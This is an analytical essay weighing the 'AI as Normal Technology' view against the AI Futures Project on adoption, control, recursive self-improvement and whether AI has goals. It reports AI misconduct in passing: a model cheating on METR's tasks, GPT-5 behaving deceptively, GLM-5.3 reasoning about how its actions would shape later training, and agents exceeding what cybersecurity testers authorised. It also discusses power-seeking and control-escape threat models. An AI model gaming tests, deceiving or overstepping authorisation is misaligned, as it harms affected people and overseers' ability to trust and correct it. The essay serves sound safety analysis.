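The longest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The project, a forecasting group whose writers include Scott Alexander, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide but declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other.

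The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also describes how the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler", and how millions of people kept asking it factual questions. In the project's scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces are the only groups that have to adopt AI quickly for the world to change.

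Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a tool's availability is not the same as its diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

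These figures are good evidence that typical use was still shallow, but they don't show how the boldest users behave. Economic growth depends on average use, whereas one careless company or one army might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Driverless cars took decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project infers that the delay came from the number of examples AI needs, which could fall, rather than from a fixed limit on learning speed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them.

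Both can be right about different tasks. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less driving practice, but would still have to wait months to see whether a new drug had side effects. Writing software and a good part of AI research require much less waiting. This is why the two sides differ most over *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 reply and to outweigh most other limits. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it would lead to superintelligence, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

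**Superintelligence.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. The AI Futures Project compares this to a 2017 joke paper that used the same kind of reasoning to purportedly prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. The project also questions why the limit of ability should lie at the level of today's best humans, since record-breakers keep raising that level.

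Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that this misreads them. They are comparing AI with people who have tools, including AI, so human ability rises as the tools improve. This comparison is reasonable for a surgeon with a better scanner, but it supports the case for continued human control only while the person still adds something to what the tool can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

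**Control.** The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is near the human level. For more capable AI, it compares the essay's safeguards to using good passwords against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an agency with a state's resources will find another way in. Intelligence agencies therefore also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. That is because they expect people to withhold power from AI systems, so that no system ever has the resources of an intelligence agency. The underlying disagreement is about whether people will be able and willing to withhold that power when handing it over is profitable.

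**Speculative risk.** The project denies that nuclear war and misalignment differ in kind. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also cites Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 about the new coronavirus. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and turned out to be right, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly.

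One case chosen with hindsight proves little, and the project also mentions a 1910 scare over Halley's Comet that proved unfounded. The example weakens the base-rate argument more than it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they never claim that the history of technology makes the probability of catastrophe low. The example also depends on the choice of reference class, since past pandemics would have given a forecaster in March 2020 good reason to worry.

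### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 both teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Both sides broadly accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

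Much of the dispute is about when strong AGI will arrive. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, because they thought developers couldn't build it in a laboratory and would need a long cycle of trial and error in the real world.

The two sides also agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should currently give AI autonomous control of critical systems. Some readers find the word "normal" much more reassuring than these points justify. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word is also a strange choice if Narayanan expects gradual progress over a few decades towards machines that can replace people in much of what they do.

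The essay doesn't cover that endpoint. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully plan for factories but not for computers. So a forecaster can't get a probability of catastrophe for the whole century from their view. Suppose a forecaster thinks strong AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within a decade, and that catastrophe has a 10% chance if it does. Their total probability of catastrophe is then at least 2%, however safe AI is in the other 80% of cases.

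### Predictions against the evidence of 2026

Some of what the two sides agreed on already looks too cautious. They expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They also wrote that AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods. Six months later, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues discussed a Google demonstration in which a team of agents wrote an operating system for $917. They criticised Google for withholding the code and logs and for describing thousands of lines of instructions as a single prompt, but they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

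The normal-technology view allows for rapid progress in capabilities, so neither surprise refutes it. But the joint statement gave limited autonomy as one reason AI would remain a tool, and that reason is now weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Taken literally, the prediction survives because a donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity voluntarily.

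The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. They thought that trained humans were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, but AI raised almost three times as much as canvassers did, so the canvassers can't have been near that limit. The essay also says that control is easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded, because a system that can't persuade its operators has fewer ways to escape their limits. It's still a big step from winning a donation to persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard.

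"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not clearly beat trained teams with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It argues that chance limits how accurate these forecasts can be, and that skilled teams are already near that limit. In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best language model on a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101 (lower is better). The benchmark's trend line had the models catching up around the end of 2026, but a tie would still be consistent with the prediction.

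**Adoption.** The evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Any productivity gains are still hard to see. But two of the three groups that the AI Futures Project singled out have adopted AI much faster. The US military used it to help choose thousands of targets in Iran, and AI companies are using their own models heavily in research.

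The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

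The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) show that its AI agents help more with some research tasks than with others. The agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

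A simple formula shows why both sides can live with these numbers. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only go twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and if it did all the work, human work would no longer limit the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect research to go about twice as fast if the remaining human work stays difficult, while the AI Futures Project would expect the same speedup on the way to full automation.

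The guide said that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which fits less well with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

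Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research doesn't matter much if harm comes only from deployment. I don't think this fully works, because their third step depends on having enough time. If models improve twice as fast, a regulator who needs ten years to respond to a problem will face twenty years' worth of change at the old pace. AI companies are also among the first to deploy their own systems, so a dangerous one could do harm inside the company before any customer used it.

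### The position in November 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restates the view that AI is a normal technology and announces a new research organisation called STABL. It charts attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the power seriously. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption take only the bottlenecks seriously. STABL aims to take both seriously.

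Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but trials would still take years. Defenders of the status quo often stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Bottlenecks are therefore partly a matter of policy, which complicates the argument that slow diffusion makes AI safer. A society that removes delays to get the benefits of AI sooner will also have less time to correct its mistakes.

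They now say that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt that progress will explode, mainly because of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In the formula's terms, they expect some of the human share of research to remain hard to automate. They have begun testing this by asking AI agents to do open-ended research and write it up. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the first papers, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

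## What it means for a technology to have goals and act on its own

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool that people control, while the AI Futures Project expects it to outgrow that role. A tool, in the ordinary sense, does nothing until someone uses it and has no aims apart from its user's. Whether AI fits that description depends on what it means for a machine to have an aim or to act on its own. People can mean at least four things by this:

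1. A function is the job a designer gives to a thing. The function of a clock is to show the time.
2. Goal-directedness means reliably steering towards an outcome, by different routes when one is blocked.
3. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step.
4. Wanting, in the full sense, involves experience. There is something it feels like to be hungry or to hope for good news.

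A thing can have a function without being goal-directed. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow contrasted a clock, which serves its owner's purpose but doesn't head for any final state, with a torpedo that seeks its target. The psychologist William James had explained in 1890 why it matters whether a thing can reach the same end by different routes. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round.

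A technology can also be goal-directed without being autonomous, or the reverse. A satnav finds a new route to the destination when a road closes, but the driver makes every turn. A clock runs for years without anyone's approval, but it doesn't steer towards any outcome.

The fear of losing control of AI depends on goal-directedness and autonomy. If a system steers towards an outcome that its owners don't intend, their attempt to switch it off is an obstacle, which a capable enough system may find a way around. If nobody approves its steps, it may also make a lot of progress towards that outcome before anyone objects. The system doesn't need feelings for this to happen. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it enjoys winning. A machine that suffered but couldn't affect anything would raise moral questions, but it wouldn't create a risk of losing control.

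Critics of human-sounding language about AI can be right about the language without having shown that AI is safe. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word does suggest a resentful employee, and forecasters can do without it. But people can still investigate whether an agent went beyond its instructions by looking at what it did, without deciding whether it resented anything.

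### When to say that a machine has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume the thing will work as its designer meant, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the intentional stance, they treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would achieve those goals if the beliefs were true.

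Chess programs show why the intentional stance is useful. A good player can often predict a strong program's next move by asking what would help the program to win. Nobody could predict the move by tracing the currents in the program's chips, and reading the code wouldn't help much either.

Dennett saw that we could explain anything's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. We could say that a lectern never moves because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. On Dennett's view, ascribing a goal to a system is worthwhile when it gives us predictions that we couldn't get as easily in a simpler way. The best test is whether the goal helps us predict what the system will do in a situation it hasn't met before.

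Whether a machine really has a goal matters little for safety, because a torpedo that behaves exactly as if it were trying to hit a ship will hit it either way. John Searle objected that a machine can behave as if it had a goal without really having one, and philosophers still argue about this.

The same behaviour can fit several goals, which makes it hard to tell which one to ascribe. A heat-seeking missile that follows a jet could be aiming at aircraft or at hot things, and a pilot can find out which by dropping a flare. Similarly, if AI developers reward a model for correct answers, the goals "give a correct answer" and "get a high score" predict the same behaviour until the model gets a question where a wrong answer would score better.

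### From a thermostat to an AI agent

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold and turns it off when the room is warm. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on for longer, so the thermostat steers towards a temperature in a minimal sense. But if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal rather than finding another way to heat the room. It is also almost fully autonomous, since nobody approves each switch. This autonomy is harmless because the thermostat can only turn the heating on or off.

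A homing missile is more plainly goal-directed. Many homing missiles use a rule called proportional navigation. If the direction from the missile to its target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The missile therefore turns whenever that direction starts to change, and turns harder the faster it changes. This lets it follow a target along paths that nobody planned. But it can only respond to an obstacle by steering, a person usually chooses the target, and the flight lasts only minutes.

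The Morris worm had far more autonomy but much less of a goal. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It deleted no files. Morris designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but he programmed one copy in seven to carry on regardless, so copies piled up until machines became too slow to use. A common but very rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. A friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that few people saw them in time.

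Morris could not call the worm back, and nobody approved its steps. It could get past some obstacles because it had several ways of getting into a machine, but Morris had written all of those ways in advance. Programmers closed them within days, and the worm could not find others. It steered only towards making the next copy of itself, and the design stance is enough to predict its behaviour. Its damage also had little to do with its function, since Morris said he had not meant to harm anything.

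In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes. According to the report by the two US market regulators, a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the market's volume without adding much demand, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

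Economists still dispute how much the big sale mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. But on any account, no program had the goal of causing a crash. Each followed a narrow rule, and the harm came from these rules interacting too fast for people to step in. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Such a short pause could work because nothing in the market had the goal of lowering prices, so nothing acted to get around the pause.

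A current AI agent differs from the worm mainly in how it deals with obstacles. An agent left overnight to fix a bug in a large program reads the code, forms a plan, makes a change and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it can look for a different cause, write a tool to help it search, or drop the plan and start again. No programmer listed these options in advance. The best way to predict the agent's next step is usually to ask what would get the bug fixed, so the intentional stance is worthwhile here in a way that it wasn't for the worm.

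The agent's goal in this case comes from the programmer's request. A change in the wording can change how hard an agent pursues that goal, sometimes in ways that nobody wants. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that the goals in the instructions significantly influenced how deceptively OpenAI's GPT-5 behaved. This makes AI look less like something with its own ambitions, but an agent can still pursue an assigned goal by means that the person who assigned it would have forbidden.

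### How much AI agents can do unaided

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three main steps:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
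3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

In a simple version of the curve, an agent with a time horizon of h hours completes a task that takes people t hours with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

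The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, although people often take it to be how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR compares them with don't know the project, so they resemble new employees or freelancers. Most jobs are also messier than these tasks, with colleagues to consult and no automatic test of success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy work. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

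The test is no longer reliable for newer models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also describes METR's attempt in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The cheating is still informative, because a system that can't pass a test in the intended way and finds another way has taken a different route to the same outcome.

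The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 or 23. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

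The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work closer to an ordinary job. Mazeika and colleagues built it from freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

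An agent with a 41% success rate still fails on most projects, so a client would have to check all its work. But the success rate rose sixteenfold in 13 months, which makes it hard to argue that AI can do little more than help people with single steps.

Both measurements are of competence rather than autonomy, which owners grant. Morris gave his worm complete autonomy in 1988, although it could do almost nothing. Competence matters because it gives people a reason to stop checking each step, which they have already begun to do. METR (2026) found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies.

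### Evidence about lasting goals

An agent that pursues its user's goal until the task is done is easier to control than one with goals that last from one task to the next. An agent with a lasting goal might behave well in a test to pursue that goal later. Researchers have looked for such goals in models' mistakes, their written reasoning, and their behavior during tests.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and looked at how their errors varied. If a model chooses the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

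error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal should make highly systematic errors. Hägele and colleagues instead found that models' errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than its shorter ones despite being about as accurate.

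Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisier. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This is evidence against the picture of AI as a single-minded schemer, but it has limits. The study tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, which are well behind those of late 2026. Incoherence is also the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose an older model has 20 points of error from bias and 20 from variance, and a newer one has 3 from bias and 7 from variance. The newer model is more incoherent, since variance makes up 70% of its error instead of 50%, but it is right much more often because both kinds of error have fallen.

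The measure can also make a flexible model look confused. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, but a model could express the same aim in many ways. For programming tasks, they measured which tests the code passed, which comes closer to showing whether a model steers towards one outcome.

The written reasoning of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, provides some evidence on the other side. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the evaluator Apollo Research report that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later versions of itself. They had not prompted this, and the tasks didn't mention training. In some cases the model reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to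 do.

The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals would need the same kind of reasoning to hide them until training ended. Højmark and Newman suspect that the model developed this habit while trying to earn reward during training. The reasoning extends beyond the current task, as one would expect of a lasting goal. However, the model reasoned this way only occasionally, and a few passages don't establish that it would keep the same goal across thousands of different situations.

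Behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is one of several accounts from 2026 of AI agents that went beyond what their testers had authorised and affected real people and organisations. In four other cases, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes, the testers had told the model it was working in a simulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a critic's list, according to which Anthropic had blamed such incidents on misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

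A model that has been misinformed about where it is may be doing its assigned task in the wrong place. That would be evidence that it pursues goals, but not that it has a lasting goal of its own. It would still matter for safety, since the people affected are no better off if the goal came from somebody's instructions.

The management scholar Mohamed El Louadi was more sceptical. In late 2025, his *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that models' faults were ordinary statistical errors and that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness". He pointed out that models flatter their users, which looks more like deference than ambition. That is a fair reading, although a system that aimed for approval would flatter people too. His broader claim that nobody had observed such awareness is harder to maintain after a year in which a model reasoned, unprompted, about its own future training.

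### Why the risk is still low

Anthropic's assessment of its models depends partly on whether they have lasting goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in general, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

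METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

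METR's earlier review of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) was more confident of this because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is itself a small base-rate argument. But METR also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

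Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem is general, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to do well on such tests. A flare can show that a heat-seeking missile follows heat rather than aircraft, but researchers don't yet have a comparable test that reliably distinguishes a model that shares their goals from one that only appears to.

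Current AI agents are clearly goal-directed within a task, far more so than a missile or a worm, though they are less reliable on longer tasks. They can already be highly autonomous when their owners allow it, and they now do enough useful work unaided that owners have a reason to allow it. There is suggestive but limited evidence that they have goals that outlast a task, and the tests are so weak that the lack of stronger evidence is not very reassuring. Nobody knows whether these agents experience anything.

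## Whether the absence of goals explains the safety of past technologies

Premise 4 of the base-rate argument is that nobody has shown a relevant difference between AI and earlier general-purpose technologies. Many people who worry about AI reply that goals are the difference. Their objection has four steps:

1. Past general-purpose technologies had no goals.
2. This is why none of them ended or subjugated humanity.
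3. Advanced AI will have goals.
4. The safety of past technologies is therefore a poor guide to the safety of advanced AI.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He worries about AI systems that plan ahead and pursue aims their makers didn't intend. More power would help such a system achieve almost any aim, so it would have a reason to gain power and to stop people taking it back. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

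*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also traces the danger to agency, meaning the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 3*), when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it is goal-directed.

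The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a related worry the "gorilla problem". Gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI.

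### Animals and companies

The first step isn't quite true, because domesticated animals are among the 24 general-purpose technologies, and they pursue goals. For example, a sheepdog heads off a straying sheep, and a goat that finds the gate shut looks for a gap in the fence. Carlsmith accepts that people create new agents when they breed animals, but notes that these agents can't learn, plan or communicate as people do.

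Animals have also escaped human control and done permanent damage. Feral cats in Australia helped wipe out more than twenty native mammal species, and nobody has managed to remove the cats from the mainland. So a goal-directed technology has already helped cause the extinction of other species. The worst harm that domesticated animals have done to people came from disease, which had nothing to do with the animals' goals. Measles, for example, probably descends from a cattle virus.

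The factory system is a harder case. A factory has only a function, but the company that owns it pursues profit and may move production abroad if one country bans a profitable practice. Carlsmith counts companies as human agents, because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. That is reasonable, but it means the first step is true partly because the goals are attributed to the owners rather than the technology.

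Companies can also subjugate people. The East India Company conquered much of India, and by the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769–1773, which Steinhardt lists among the events that killed more than 1% of humanity. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, so one group of people could still take power from another, though Indians did not regain control.

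A more accurate first step would be that no past technology both had goals and could plan as well as people do, unless people were doing the planning. This weaker claim is enough for the objection, but it makes the ability to plan as important as having goals.

### Other reasons why past technologies were safe

The second step says that technologies were safe because they lacked goals. Some examples outside the list of 24 help to test this:

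| | Steers towards outcomes | Does not steer towards outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Could kill a large share of humanity | Armies | Nuclear weapons, large asteroids |
| Could not do so by itself | Horses | Water wheels |

Nuclear weapons have no goals, but they are still extremely dangerous. Asteroids also lack goals, and one helped wipe out most animal species 66 million years ago. Horses do have goals, yet they have been a fairly safe technology. A horse can throw its rider, but it needs a rider to take part in a conquest. The amount of destruction a thing can cause therefore seems to matter more for extinction than whether it has goals.

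An asteroid could kill everyone, but it couldn't govern people. Agents with goals, such as armies, states and companies, carried out every conquest in history. The absence of goals is therefore a much more plausible explanation of why no technology has subjugated humanity than of why none has caused extinction. Even so, this explanation isn't certain, because a technology without goals could still disempower people if they gradually became unable to manage without it.

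Most of the 24 technologies lacked goals, but they were also weak, slow to spread and useless without people to run them. Because these traits nearly always occurred together, the historical record can't show which of them made the technologies safe. But a medieval water wheel fixed to a riverbank could not have destroyed humanity even if that had been its goal. Bronze, printing presses and most of the other older technologies also had too little destructive power to cause extinction, whether or not they had goals.

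For more powerful technologies, dependence on human operators was often an important protection. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. The system's lack of goals did nothing to make it safe. Petrov was the protection, because he could doubt the report and had every reason to hope it was wrong.

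People also corrected many technologies, such as leaded petrol and CFCs, after seeing the harm they did, and slow diffusion sometimes gave people time to do so. Luck is another explanation. If Crutzen was right that bromine compounds would have destroyed far more ozone than CFCs did, the ozone layer survived partly because chlorine was cheaper.

These rival explanations weaken the second step, but they don't restore the base-rate argument, because each describes a protection that advanced AI might lack. An AI system that could design pathogens would have great destructive power. One that ran without supervision would have no one like Petrov to intervene, and nobody can rely on being lucky again. An objector can therefore drop the second step and argue that AI may lack whatever kept past technologies safe.

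But this version needs a separate argument for each protection, and which protections remain depends on the AI system. A program that reads X-rays and can only send its results to a doctor keeps most of the old protections, no matter how advanced it is, while an agent with access to a company's servers and bank accounts has lost several of them.

### Whether advanced AI must have goals

Critics of the third step say that AI isn't the kind of thing that has goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes language models as "prediction without steering", and the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans as ordinary software that engineers can read. That description doesn't fit today's coding agents, whose plans come largely from the language model.

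The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* reports a different criticism, that AI can't truly collaborate with people because it lacks moral agency and responsibility. That may be right, but a system can steer towards an outcome without being responsible for it, as a homing missile does.

At the other extreme, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), calls AI systems real and mysterious creatures. He contrasts them with a pile of clothes on a chair that only looks like a creature in the dark. The comparison conveys his view well but doesn't give skeptics a reason to accept it.

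In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect AI to have goals. They imagine an AI that has to cure a disease. It would have to work out what it needed to know, design experiments and persist when they failed. They argue that if companies want AI that can solve very hard problems, they will tend to produce AI that pursues outcomes tenaciously. They admit that a system with better intuitions about drugs and little tenacity might solve some problems, perhaps including Alzheimer's disease.

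Bengio and colleagues think developers could build AI without goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world. Researchers could ask it which experiment to run next, or how likely another AI's proposed action is to do harm. If such a system worked and stayed free of goals, it would resemble past technologies in the respect that matters to the objection, so their record would be a better guide to its safety.

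Carlsmith likewise expects many useful AI systems to do narrow tasks, such as translation, that need no long-term planning. But he also expects strong demand for systems that can plan, because people want to automate long tasks such as running a company. AI companies are already selling agents, so for now the third step looks more likely true than false.

### Hazards that adapt

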